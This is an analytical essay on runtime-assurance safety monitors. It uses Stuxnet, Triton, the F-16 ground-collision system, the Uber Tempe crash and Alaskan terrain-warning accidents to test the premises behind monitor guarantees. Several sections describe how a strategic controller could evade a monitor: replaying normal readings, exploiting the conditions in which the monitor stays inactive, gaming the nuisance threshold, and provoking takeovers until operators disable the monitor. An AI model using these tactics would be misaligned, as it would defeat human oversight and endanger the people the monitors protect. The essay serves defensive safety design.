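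One repair is for the safety layer to ignore the lanes the network reports and use the measured steering angle to predict the strip of road the car is about to cover, braking for any obstacle in it. That would have stopped the car in the example. But the advanced layer could still swerve towards an obstacle at the last moment, so the strip must include every turn the car could make before the safety layer could stop it. At higher speeds, the wider strip may cover much of the neighbouring lane and bring back the unnecessary stops. Alternatively, the safety layer could check the lanes against a map, but it would need a trusted measurement of the car's position.

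Information that only makes the safety layer more cautious, such as a report of an extra obstacle, is less of a problem because a false report can trigger the layer unnecessarily but can't hide a danger.

### Separate or shared sensing

Independent sensing costs more and often gives a poorer picture. In the neighbouring-lane test, six journeys out of ten were lost without the network's lanes. Sharing the network recovers that performance, but then a single error or falsehood can mislead both the controller and the monitor. GUARDIAN shows that a monitor can share perception and still give a guarantee against any controller. That guarantee holds only while the assumed error bounds are true, and the set of possible states looks the same whether they are true or not.

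Even a crude second sensor can sometimes reveal a false bound. Suppose GUARDIAN's set puts the taxiing aircraft between 5.5 and 8.0 m from the centreline, while a satellite receiver puts it between 9 and 11 m. The two ranges don't overlap, so at least one bound must be wrong, and the safety controller can stop the aircraft without knowing which. If the ranges overlap, both bounds may still be wrong, but a strategic controller would need to find a place where the two sensors err in compatible ways, which is harder if they have different weaknesses. A camera and a LiDAR are a poor pair because fog degrades both.

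## Stuxnet and Triton: harm the monitor did not measure, and an attack on the monitor itself

The earlier examples took place in simulations and laboratories, where researchers chose what the attacker would try. Intruders put the Stuxnet malware into a working uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran, and the Triton malware into a working petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. Neither plant used Simplex, but each had controllers that ran the process and a separate system meant to protect it, so the two incidents test most of the same premises.

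### Drives and protection at Natanz

An enrichment centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a thin, fast rotor to separate lighter molecules from heavier ones. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how the plant connected 164 centrifuges into a group called a cascade and ran it with two control systems. The drive system held the rotors at 63,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The Cascade Protection System dealt with breakdowns, which were common because the centrifuges had an old, unreliable design. If a centrifuge began to vibrate, the protection system closed its valves and isolated it from the others. If it isolated several in the same stage, gas pressure rose there and an exhaust valve opened to relieve it.

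In Simplex terms, the drive controllers were the advanced controller, and the protection system was roughly a decision module and safety controller combined. The protection system mainly protected the cascade from broken centrifuges and didn't measure how much life an intact rotor had left.

### Damage through pressure

The earliest known variant of Stuxnet attacked the protection system itself. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues report in *Stuxnet 0.5* that someone submitted this variant to a malware-scanning service in November 2007. Langner says nobody identified it as malware until about six years later.

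This variant took over the protection system's controllers and waited for particular process conditions. It then closed valves so that gas kept entering the centrifuges but couldn't leave, and the rising pressure put extra stress on the rotors. Langner found that it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack. The replay went to both the control room and the legitimate protection program, which kept running although its commands no longer reached the valves.

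Analysts disagree about what some of the valves did. McDonald and colleagues describe them as controlling the flow of gas into and out of the stages. The Langner Group identifies the first fifteen as overpressure relief valves, based partly on the flow arrows on a control-room screen filmed in 2010. If the Langner Group is right, the malware disabled the part of the protection system that would have relieved the pressure.

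Langner infers that the attackers wanted to make rotors fail early, not to destroy the cascade at once. The malware monitored the state of the centrifuges closely, apparently so it could stop before too many broke. Hundreds of simultaneous failures would have led Iranian engineers to look for a cause. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) likewise concludes that the attack could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operator suspicious.

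A strategic controller would be expected to behave this way, choosing when to act and avoiding an obvious plant failure. McDonald and colleagues call the variant's success unclear, and they take the attackers' later change of method as a sign that it hadn't fully met their goals.

### Damage through speed

The variant that security researchers discovered in 2010 attacked the drive system instead. About once a month, it changed the speed of the rotors. In one run it sped them up by a third, to 84,600 rpm, for 15 minutes. In the next it slowed them almost to a stop, at 120 rpm, and brought them back up to speed, which took 50 minutes in all. As they slow down and speed up, the rotors pass through critical speeds at which they vibrate, and each time they do, they can break.

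During these runs, the later variant suspended the normal control program, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating. Any display that read them would have kept showing the last normal value, and since rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, a frozen reading looked right. Many accounts claim that Stuxnet replayed recorded readings during these runs too, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about it. Langner points out that staff could have heard the rotors slow down if they had taken off their ear protection in the hall.

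The protection system kept working throughout the attack and isolated any centrifuge whose rotor cracked. The attackers didn't need to defeat it, because it wasn't designed to prevent the harm they were causing.

Mohan and colleagues use Stuxnet to illustrate the same limit in S3A. They write that Simplex can generally protect a system only against "properties known up front to result in unsafe states". If the decision module didn't monitor how Stuxnet varied the motors' speed, the damaging commands would still reach the plant.

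The overspeed runs would have been easy to specify as unsafe. Mohan and colleagues give the normal range of the drives as 807 to 1,210 Hz, or about 48,000 to 73,000 rpm. A decision module with that upper limit and a trustworthy speed sensor would have blocked them. The slow-downs are harder to rule out, because every rotor has to pass through the critical speeds whenever it starts or stops. Each of these speeds is acceptable in passing, and the damage comes from making the rotor pass through them too often.

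### Extra failures among many

Gradual damage was also hard to notice because centrifuges often broke in normal operation. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* puts the normal failure rate at up to 10 per cent a year. Langner says about 4,000 centrifuges were running in the summer of 2010. At a 10 per cent annual rate, about 33 would fail in a typical month, and chance alone would often move that count up or down by six. Even if the engineers knew the normal rate exactly, they would need five or six months to distinguish five extra failures a month from chance.

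Iran also had about 5,000 spare centrifuges, so it could replace broken ones quickly. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, so it gave no warning either. For the same reasons, outsiders can't tell how many centrifuges Stuxnet broke. Langner accepts that the plant's known problems in 2009 could have had another cause.

### Adding wear to the plant's state

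Engineers can extend the guarantee to gradual damage by treating accumulated wear as a state variable. An example with invented numbers shows how this might work for a centrifuge.

Suppose a rotor may break once its wear $w$ passes 10,000 units. An hour of normal running adds 1 unit, a 15-minute overspeed run adds 300, and each passage through the critical speeds adds 200. The safety controller can only shut the rotor down, which takes it through the critical speeds once more and so adds 200 units. The controller must therefore act by the time $w$ reaches 9,800.

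Starting a new rotor uses 200 units, and normal running then uses 730 a month, so the rotor reaches 9,800 after about 13 months. If a strategic controller carries out an overspeed run one month and a slow-down and restart the next, it adds an average of 350 units a month. The rotor then reaches 9,800 after about 9 months. The decision module still retires it before it breaks, so the guarantee holds, but the controller has shortened the rotor's life by about four months.

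To prevent that as well, the decision module needs an allowance that grows with time. If $t$ is the rotor's age in months, the module can let the advanced controller keep a rotor running only if

$$w + 200 \le \min(10{,}000,\; 400 + 800t).$$

The 200 on the left reserves enough for a shutdown. On the right, 400 covers one start and one shutdown, and 800 a month is slightly more than normal running uses. No controller can now wear the rotor out in less than 12 months. To stop and restart the rotor, a controller would have to run it normally for nearly six months first or leave it idle for about two weeks before the restart. A controller can still reduce the plant's production somewhat, but it can no longer wear out rotors unnoticed.

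This repair depends on several things that the ordinary guarantee doesn't need:

- **A model of wear.** Engineers can't easily measure the wear of a spinning rotor, so the module has to calculate it, and the result must never be too low. If a rotor really wears 20 per cent faster than the model predicts, it could break at a calculated wear of about 8,300. A model that counted only speed would have missed the pressure attack completely.
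- **An unbroken record of true readings.** If a position sensor gives a false reading, the next true one corrects the estimate. False readings in a running total stay there until someone replaces the rotor. While Stuxnet replayed its 21 seconds of normal pressure, the module would have recorded only normal wear.
- **A protected counter.** The total has to survive every restart of the computer, and someone has to reset it for each new rotor. The reset therefore joins the trusted base, since an intruder who could trigger it would make an old rotor look new.

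The safety controller also can't reverse wear the way it can steer a pendulum back to upright. It can only stop causing more wear. That is enough for a centrifuge, which can stand idle, but not for an aircraft wing in flight.

### Triton's two shutdowns

Many dangerous plants have a *safety instrumented system*, which runs separately from the normal controllers. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains that the safety system checks for conditions such as dangerous pressure or temperature and can respond by stopping machinery or cutting off heating, whatever the normal controllers command. The safety system does the jobs of both the decision module and the safety controller, which the Simplex proof assumes are trustworthy.

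In 2017, intruders reprogrammed some of these safety controllers in Saudi Arabia. They used malware that analysts named Triton, after the Triconex controllers made by Schneider Electric. The plant was the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea coast, according to Hart Energy's *Russian Agents Charged Targeting US Nuclear Plant, Saudi Oil Refinery*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* reports an indictment that dates the intrusion to between May and September 2017. (An indictment is only an allegation.)

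E&E News, which covers the energy industry, gives the fullest account of the incident. On a Saturday in June 2017, a Triconex unit shut down part of the complex, although everything seemed to be working normally. Schneider Electric's specialists treated the shutdown as an apparent malfunction. They tested the controller on site and in their laboratory but found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

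At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the plant again. The control-room engineers saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time the investigators searched more widely and found unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. They then found Triton, which had compromised at least six safety controllers. The plant stayed down for more than a week.

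Analysts told E&E News that the June shutdown was a missed opportunity to find the intruders, who then had more than a month to try again. Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that the malware in the second attempt was designed specifically for the plant's model of controller. Several weeks after the August shutdown, the alleged intruder broke into a file server to find out how the company had responded.

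### Why the fail-safe shutdown helped

Both shutdowns were nuisance triggers, in that no dangerous pressure or temperature in the process caused them. They happened because the safety controllers also check themselves. Each Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on the output. The *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) says the system began a safe shutdown when a validation check on its code failed.

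The designers had set the system to shut down the process when a controller couldn't confirm that it was working properly. This stopped the process while the safety system was unreliable, and it led to the discovery of the malware. If the system had continued despite its errors, the plant would have kept running without dependable protection.

This is only weak evidence that such checks would stop a more careful intruder. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. Voting detects a processor that disagrees with the other two, which is how a random fault usually appears, but three processors running the same altered program would agree.

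### What an altered safety controller could have done

According to the Department of Justice, the intruders designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing to operate normally. Dragos says an intruder could use it to make the safety system shut the plant down for no reason, or to change the safety system's settings so that it failed to act in an emergency.

Suppose a vessel normally operates at 12 bar and can withstand 30, and the safety controller cuts off the heating at 20. If an intruder raises that threshold to 40, normal operation doesn't change. The safety controller is still on, and it correctly reports that the pressure is below its threshold. But the decision module is now testing the plant against the wrong region, so the induction behind the guarantee fails. The operators might not find out until the pressure passes 20 bar and the heating stays on.

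Ordinarily, an accident would also require a separate fault that raised the pressure, and such faults are rare. But according to E&E News, investigators concluded that the intruders had also breached the control system that ran the process. The intruders could have made sure that the safety system wouldn't respond, then caused the emergency themselves. The leader of the investigation said the worst case was a release of toxic gas or an explosion.

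Dragos was more cautious in its 2017 report, which it wrote without the files that held the replacement logic. It said that Triton's exact effect on safety was unknown, that causing physical damage would have required detailed knowledge of this plant, and that other safeguards might have limited the damage. The FBI later concluded that the intruders had complete remote control of the safety system and could have caused serious damage and deaths if the plant had entered an unsafe state. The two accounts are compatible. The intruders could have removed one layer of protection, but nobody has shown publicly that they were ready to get past the rest.

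### Would a secure Simplex design have prevented this?

Defenders of Simplex can fairly reply that neither plant had the protections that a secure version of it requires. If Natanz had connected its sensors and valves directly to a separate trusted chip, as S3A does, malware on the ordinary controllers couldn't have replayed false pressure readings to the protection system or cut it off from the valves. S3A's timing monitor would probably have detected the speed attack too, because Stuxnet suspended the normal control program for up to an hour, which would have stopped that program's regular messages. Triton couldn't have reprogrammed a chip that doesn't allow changes while it is running.

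This reply is convincing for the premises that the state estimate is true and that nothing can interfere with the switch, as long as the barrier stays in place. But the Triconex controllers already had such a barrier. Each has a physical key, and Dragos reports that nobody can change the program arbitrarily while the key is in the "run" position. At the Saudi plant, someone had left it in the "program" position during normal operation. The FBI now recommends an alarm whenever this happens. This failure of the premise that the monitor stays enabled is easy to overlook, because the safety system was still running and had lost only the protection of its program.

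Plants also have practical reasons to weaken the isolation of their safety systems. Dragos explains that many plants connect these systems to the ordinary control network because this saves wiring and gives operators useful data. With a separate network, an engineer has to walk to the safety workstation to make a change.

Maintenance staff need access even to a well-isolated plant. Langner argues that Stuxnet reached Natanz on the laptops and USB sticks of authorised contractors who didn't know they were carrying it. Restricting S3A's chip to authorised engineers wouldn't help if one of them unknowingly installed an infected update. Older plants may not be able to adopt S3A at all because, as Mohan and colleagues acknowledge, it needs a place to insert a decision module between the controller and the plant.

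Separate hardware wouldn't fix an incomplete safety property. A perfectly isolated module at Natanz that checked only gas pressure and vibration would still have let the speed commands through. The timing monitor also wouldn't have helped if the drive controller had acted strategically from the start.

The incidents provide the least evidence about the premise that the plant model is correct, because neither attack is known to have exploited a wrong prediction by the protection system. They suggest how much an outsider must learn before exploiting a gap in the safety property. Langner believes Stuxnet's developers must have tested it on a working cascade containing real uranium hexafluoride, and he estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. A strategic controller could learn much of what an outsider needs to know from its daily work running the plant.

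## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft: keeping false takeovers rare

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is an in-service runtime-assurance system in which the advanced controller is a human pilot. When the pilot is about to fly into the ground, the system takes over, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot.

Hobbs and colleagues describe one such takeover over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity), and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student was unconscious and couldn't respond to the cockpit warning or the instructor's radio calls. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

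Unlike the intruders at Natanz, a pilot normally wants what the monitor is there to protect. Much of the design depends on that.

### Predicting the recovery

Hobbs and colleagues class Auto GCAS as implicit Simplex, because it simulates the recovery during flight. Skoog, in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a 2009 briefing by the project's manager at NASA, sets out the steps:

1. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The path includes a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. The prediction allows for the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust.
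2. It scans a stored digital map of the terrain ahead and keeps the highest point in each band of distance, which reduces the landscape to a two-dimensional profile.
3. It compares the path with the profile, allowing for errors in both.
4. If the path would no longer clear the profile, the autopilot flies the recovery. It gives control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

A pilot can therefore dive straight at a mountain without a takeover, as long as a recovery starting at that moment would still work.

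The F-16 climbs well enough to need only one recovery manoeuvre, but heavier aircraft need a choice of turns and climbs. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016) tests an algorithm that predicts three or five escape paths. The algorithm waits until all of them would hit the ground, then takes the one with the longest time to impact. A time margin is added so that this path still avoids the ground. Extra paths allow a later takeover, but by then no other planned escape is left, so the prediction for the chosen path has to be right.

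### Why avoiding collisions comes third

Skoog lists the design criteria in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

The first criterion means that the system acts only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a navigation failure could otherwise cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore stays inactive if a subsystem it needs has failed. It also stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The Triconex controllers in Saudi Arabia did the opposite and shut the plant down when safe operation was in doubt. Unlike a refinery, an aircraft in flight can't stop safely, and it usually has a competent pilot.

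The second criterion outranks the third because pilots can turn the system off. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reported that pilots quickly learned to ignore earlier ground-collision warnings or switched them off. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed despite all the warning systems the Air Force had added. An automatic takeover is more intrusive than a warning, and one pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off.

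A more cautious design can prevent fewer collisions if pilots switch it off more often. As an invented example, suppose a system prevents 98 per cent of ground collisions and every pilot leaves it on. Taking over earlier raises that to 99.5 per cent, but the extra nuisance triggers lead pilots to switch it off on 5 per cent of flights. If those flights are as dangerous as the rest, the system prevents only 94.5 per cent of collisions.

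Nuisance triggers can also be dangerous in themselves. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's documentation of an open-source version for small aircraft, notes that repeated fly-ups could distract or disorient a pilot.

### Measuring a nuisance trigger

A takeover counts as nuisance-free if it happens after an aware pilot would have pulled up. To quantify this, engineers had to measure when pilots pull up. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated the timing, the aggressiveness of the manoeuvre and their anxiety. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that the anxiety rating helped to identify runs in which a pilot had pulled up earlier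 or later than intended.

The study measured each recovery by its *time available*, which is how much longer the pilot could have waited and still just cleared the ground with the hardest possible recovery. It found that a takeover with less than 1.5 seconds available is nuisance-free, while an earlier one is likely to annoy the pilot. Lyons and colleagues call this interval the *nuisance budget*.

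Earlier work had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide because it ignores how fast the aircraft is descending. At 200 m/s, an aircraft in a 45-degree dive loses 212 m of height in 1.5 seconds, while one in a 10-degree dive loses 52 m. A single height limit would trigger too late in the first dive or needlessly early in the second.

Pilots also wanted the recovery to be aggressive. By a calculation that ignores changes in speed, a 3 g pull from the steeper dive would have to start about 1.9 seconds earlier than a 5 g pull, which is more than the nuisance budget.

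This threshold came from fighter pilots and fighter missions. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) argue in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* that research on ground-collision avoidance still pays too little attention to nuisances. There is less evidence for light aircraft. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) report few nuisances in 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*. Even zero nuisances in that time would be compatible with a rate of about one every 20 hours.

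### Flight tests and pilots' acceptance

By 2009, a research F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years of development, with more than 40 evaluation pilots. Skoog reports that the system also prevented the loss of that aircraft in 1995.

To test the production version, crews flew at real terrain and relied on the system to pull up. The plan Skoog describes began with simulation, followed by runs that left the crew at least four seconds to react if the recovery failed. The crew then reduced this margin to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if they reached the limit of their comfort. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups in 103 flights without a failure. After the tests finished in autumn 2010, engineers adjusted the predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* says these changes widened the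 protection and reduced the potential for nuisance fly-ups.

Pilots still had to accept the system. Air Force Materiel Command quotes General Hoffman describing the project as getting "perhaps an unwilling customer" to embrace a technology. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly for its ability to avoid false alarms. The pilots also liked that the manoeuvre matches their training, and that two arrowheads on the head-up display move towards each other as a takeover approaches. The sample was small and unusual, since these were test pilots who knew the system well, but their answers fit the earlier experience with warnings.

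The US Air Force began fielding Auto GCAS on the F-16 in 2014. The system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September of that year, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The F-35 received the system in 2019. The US Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's F-16s will also get it.

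### The price of waiting

A later takeover causes fewer nuisance triggers but leaves less room for error in the model, just as a smaller margin did for the braking car. In Auto GCAS, the limit on nuisance triggers therefore restricts how much error the designers can allow for. Skoog names three sources of error that the flight tests had to measure: the navigation system, the terrain map and the autopilot's precision. If the combined worst-case error from these sources takes up more than 1.5 seconds, no takeover point is both safe and nuisance-free.

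Map accuracy matters most in shallow dives. If the ground is 50 m higher than the map shows, the error uses up 0.35 seconds in the 45-degree dive above but 1.44 seconds, almost the whole budget, in the 10-degree dive. A more accurate map is therefore better than a wider buffer, because it makes late takeovers safer without making the system take over earlier.

Pilots can also adjust the trade-off. The "norm" mode has adequate buffers for most flying, while the "min" mode reduces them for low-level flight and gives less protection. The pilot benefits from a later takeover in "min" mode, since flying low may be part of the mission, but is also the one who dies if the buffer is too small.

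### A controller that gains from a late takeover

A conscious, well-oriented pilot will nearly always pull up before the system does. If an aircraft reaches the takeover point, the pilot is probably unconscious, disoriented or distracted, so the system can take control without detecting the pilot's condition. Aircraft rarely reach that point, which also limits how often an error in the model can cause a crash.

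Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who trusts the system too much, believing it will always work, might fly more aggressively or use it "as a combat tool". The arrowheads on the display would show the pilot how much room was left. They don't report that any pilot did this.

If the advanced controller were instead software that earned a higher reward for flying low and lost nothing when the system pulled it up, it would have good reason to fly to the takeover point on every mission. If one recovery in 1,000 failed there because of an error in the model, the aircraft would crash about once in 1,000 flights. A fault that rare would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of never appearing in the 1,670 test fly-ups, and the 11 credited saves would almost certainly not have revealed it.

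The usual performance figure would also be less informative if the controller were strategic. Lyons and colleagues say the designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of historical accidents. That figure depends on how pilots have crashed, and a strategic controller could look for situations like those in the remaining 2 per cent.

A strategic controller could also exploit the conditions in which the system stays inactive. For example, it might deliberately fly too slowly for an automatic recovery just before hitting a hillside, which a pilot has no reason to do. The system would then leave the controller in charge without any fault or intrusion.

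The definition of a nuisance also fails when the controller is strategic. The 1995 study worked because the pilots' comfort limit reflected their wish to survive. In the same study, a strategic controller could wait until the last instant in every run, which would shrink the nuisance budget almost to nothing. S3A's timing monitor had the same weakness because it was calibrated on the controller it checked.

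As with the braking car, the takeover point for such a controller would have to cover the worst case, even if that meant frequent interruptions. With no pilot on board, those interruptions would reduce performance somewhat but wouldn't disorient anyone. The people responsible for the mission might still object to them.

### The pilot's right to override

Auto GCAS lets the pilot interrupt a recovery, start one manually or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues list the power to interrupt under "do no harm" and the off switch under "do not interfere". The pilot may know of something the computer doesn't account for, such as another aircraft directly above.

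An unconscious pilot can't interrupt a recovery, so the power to do so does no harm in a case like the one over Arizona. It is riskier when the pilot is disoriented, because a pilot who wrongly feels that the aircraft is level might fight a correct recovery. The designers accepted that risk. The off switch helped to win pilots' trust, so more of them probably flew with the protection on.

If a strategic controller could operate the same controls, it could cancel every takeover, and the guarantee would no longer hold. An autonomous aircraft would need to keep the switch, the mode selector and the interrupt in the trusted base, where people could use them but the advanced controller could not.

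## Safety monitors that people switched off

The designers of Auto GCAS kept false takeovers rare because they expected pilots to switch off a system that interrupted them too often. Two fatal accidents in the United States show what can happen when false alarms aren't rare. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a self-driving test car hit a pedestrian after Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, to limit false alarms. Near Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2015, a sightseeing aircraft hit a mountain with its terrain warnings switched off, in an area where they often sounded unnecessarily. Neither vehicle used Simplex, and nobody was trying to defeat its safety systems, but both accidents are relevant because Simplex assumes that the monitor stays enabled.

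### A one-second wait in Tempe

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the Tempe crash from the car's data. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s) at night when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing.

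The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The software then held off braking for one second, which Uber called *action suppression*, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert her. After that, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

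In the constructed braking example, switching 0.1 s late caused a crash at the same speed. Uber's delay of 1 s was ten times as long, and it applied only when the car needed to brake hard.

The limit on how fast braking could build up also mattered. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the woman when it recognised the emergency. If it had started braking immediately but stayed within both limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

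The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which was closer to an independent monitor. Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber did this because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between the two systems' commands, not because of false alarms. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

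That left the operator as the main protection. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors. The agency estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It also found that disabling Volvo's system and the rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk.

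The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system. It asked the federal road-safety regulator to require companies testing automated cars to submit safety assessments, and to evaluate those assessments. It also asked Arizona to have experts review applications for testing.

Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 with two people in each car. It had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on priority rules for the brakes, so that Volvo's system could stay on. It had also phased out action suppression, and the car now braked even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking. But the new tests ran at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about what would have happened at 45 mph.

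### Terrain warnings in Alaska

The NTSB's *Collision with Terrain* (2017) describes the crash of a Promech Air floatplane returning cruise passengers to Ketchikan in poor weather. The usual route passed two similar mountains before turning west. The pilot turned after the first and flew into high ground, and he and his eight passengers died.

The aircraft carried a terrain awareness and warning system, which compares its position with a stored map and can announce "pull up". The standard for this class of equipment required warnings below 700 feet of clearance in cruise flight. But the regulations allowed the aircraft to cruise as low as 500 feet, so a pilot flying normally and legally could still trigger warnings. Several Promech pilots said they sometimes silenced the warnings with the inhibit switch. Investigators found the switch set to inhibit in the wreckage, and a passenger's photograph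 shows it in the same position during the flight.

The warnings might have helped, since an active system would probably have been warning by roughly 30 seconds before impact, when recorded altitudes put the aircraft about 600 feet above a ridge. But a pilot who had often heard the same warning on safe flights might have ignored it. The NTSB attributed the accident to the pilot's decision to keep flying visually into cloud and to a company culture that tacitly endorsed flying in hazardous weather. It separately concluded that nuisance alerts, and pilots' switching off warnings because of them, prevent these systems from providing the intended protection.

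The best measurement of that effect comes from another aircraft, a Hageland Aviation plane that crashed in Alaska in 2013. Its terrain alerts had been off for 9,277 of its 12,206 operating hours, or 76 per cent. In 2016 another Hageland aircraft hit a mountain near Togiak. Frantz (2018), in *Hageland Aviation Cessna 208B Grand Caravan*, a presentation for the NTSB, reports that a simulation of the flight produced nearly continuous alerts and that the crew had probably inhibited them. The company had given its pilots no formal guidance on using the inhibit switch.

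The 76 per cent figure is good evidence that crews routinely flew with the alerts off, and the Promech interviews suggest why. But the figure comes from one aircraft and doesn't show how often pilots respond to a warning after hearing a given number of false ones. The NTSB cites research published by Sorkin in 1988 for the general effect that frequent false alarms reduce people's confidence in an alarm.

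Fixing the threshold took years. In 2017 the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to reduce nuisance alerts without losing the protection. The FAA gave the problem to a joint committee with industry, according to Informa Markets' *Technical improvements are being developed for low-altitude, low-visibility flight*. Anchorage Daily News' *Terrain warning system in floatplane that crashed near Ketchikan was turned off* (2018) reports another crash in the area, after which the operator repeated the NTSB's request. RTCA (2020), which develops aviation standards, gives a required en route clearance of 500 feet for the same class of equipment under a newer standard. That matches the legal minimum, so an aircraft flying at the minimum would still be on the threshold. New standards may also be slow to reach old aircraft. In 2015 Promech's equipment was still using a 2003 terrain map,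 although an update had been available since 2007.

The FAA has also sent operators a notice about the complacency that comes from routine use of the inhibit switch. Better training may help, but it doesn't remove the nuisance alerts that led pilots to use the switch.

### Why most triggers can be false

The Alaskan alerts came from a threshold that didn't suit the way people flew. Even a well-chosen threshold can produce mostly false triggers if the monitor checks often and real danger is rare.

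Suppose a decision module makes 50 checks a second for eight hours a day, or 1.44 million checks. If one check in 100,000 wrongly triggers a takeover, there are 14.4 nuisance triggers a day. If a real hazard occurs once in 1,000 days and the module always catches it, the share of triggers that are real is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 14.4} \approx 0.00007,$$

or about 0.007 per cent. The operator sits through about 14,400 nuisance triggers for every real one. For half the triggers to be real, the module could make only one false detection in 1.44 billion checks.

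This estimate counts each false detection as a separate interruption, but real errors often persist. A reflection that causes a false sensor reading for half a second would affect 25 checks in a row, but the operator would see only one takeover. If every error lasted that long, the same rate of false detections would cause an interruption only about every other day.

If the errors were independent, requiring two positive checks in a row would reduce nuisance triggers to about one in 19 years and delay a real takeover by only 0.02 s, or 0.4 m at 20 m/s. Uber's wait worked on a similar principle, but the car travelled 20 m during it. A wait is compatible with the Simplex guarantee if the designer adds it to the switching margin so that the takeover starts earlier, but Uber's software did not start earlier to compensate.

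### How a controller could get its monitor switched off

A constructed model shows when an operator might give up on a monitor. Suppose each interruption costs \$50, and the monitor's expected benefit is \$500 a day, because it prevents a \$500,000 accident once in 1,000 days. With $n$ triggers a day, the operator's net gain in dollars is

$$500 - 50n.$$

An operator who considers only these amounts keeps the monitor if it triggers fewer than ten times a day and switches it off if it triggers more than ten times. The 14.4 nuisance triggers in the last example would cost \$720 a day, so this operator would switch the monitor off.

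Operators tolerate fewer triggers if other people bear most of the harm, as pedestrians do when a car hits them. An operator who would pay only a fifth of the cost of an accident values the monitor at \$100 a day, and switches it off if it triggers more than twice a day.

Suppose the monitor causes only two nuisance triggers a day and the operator bears the full cost of an accident, so the monitor is clearly worth keeping. A strategic controller then drives the plant to the takeover line nine more times a day. Each takeover is correct, and the safety controller recovers the plant every time. But the total is now 11 triggers and \$550 a day, so the operator switches off a sound monitor in which the controller found no flaw. A more accurate monitor would hardly help, because even with no nuisance triggers, the controller would only have to provoke 11 takeovers instead of nine.

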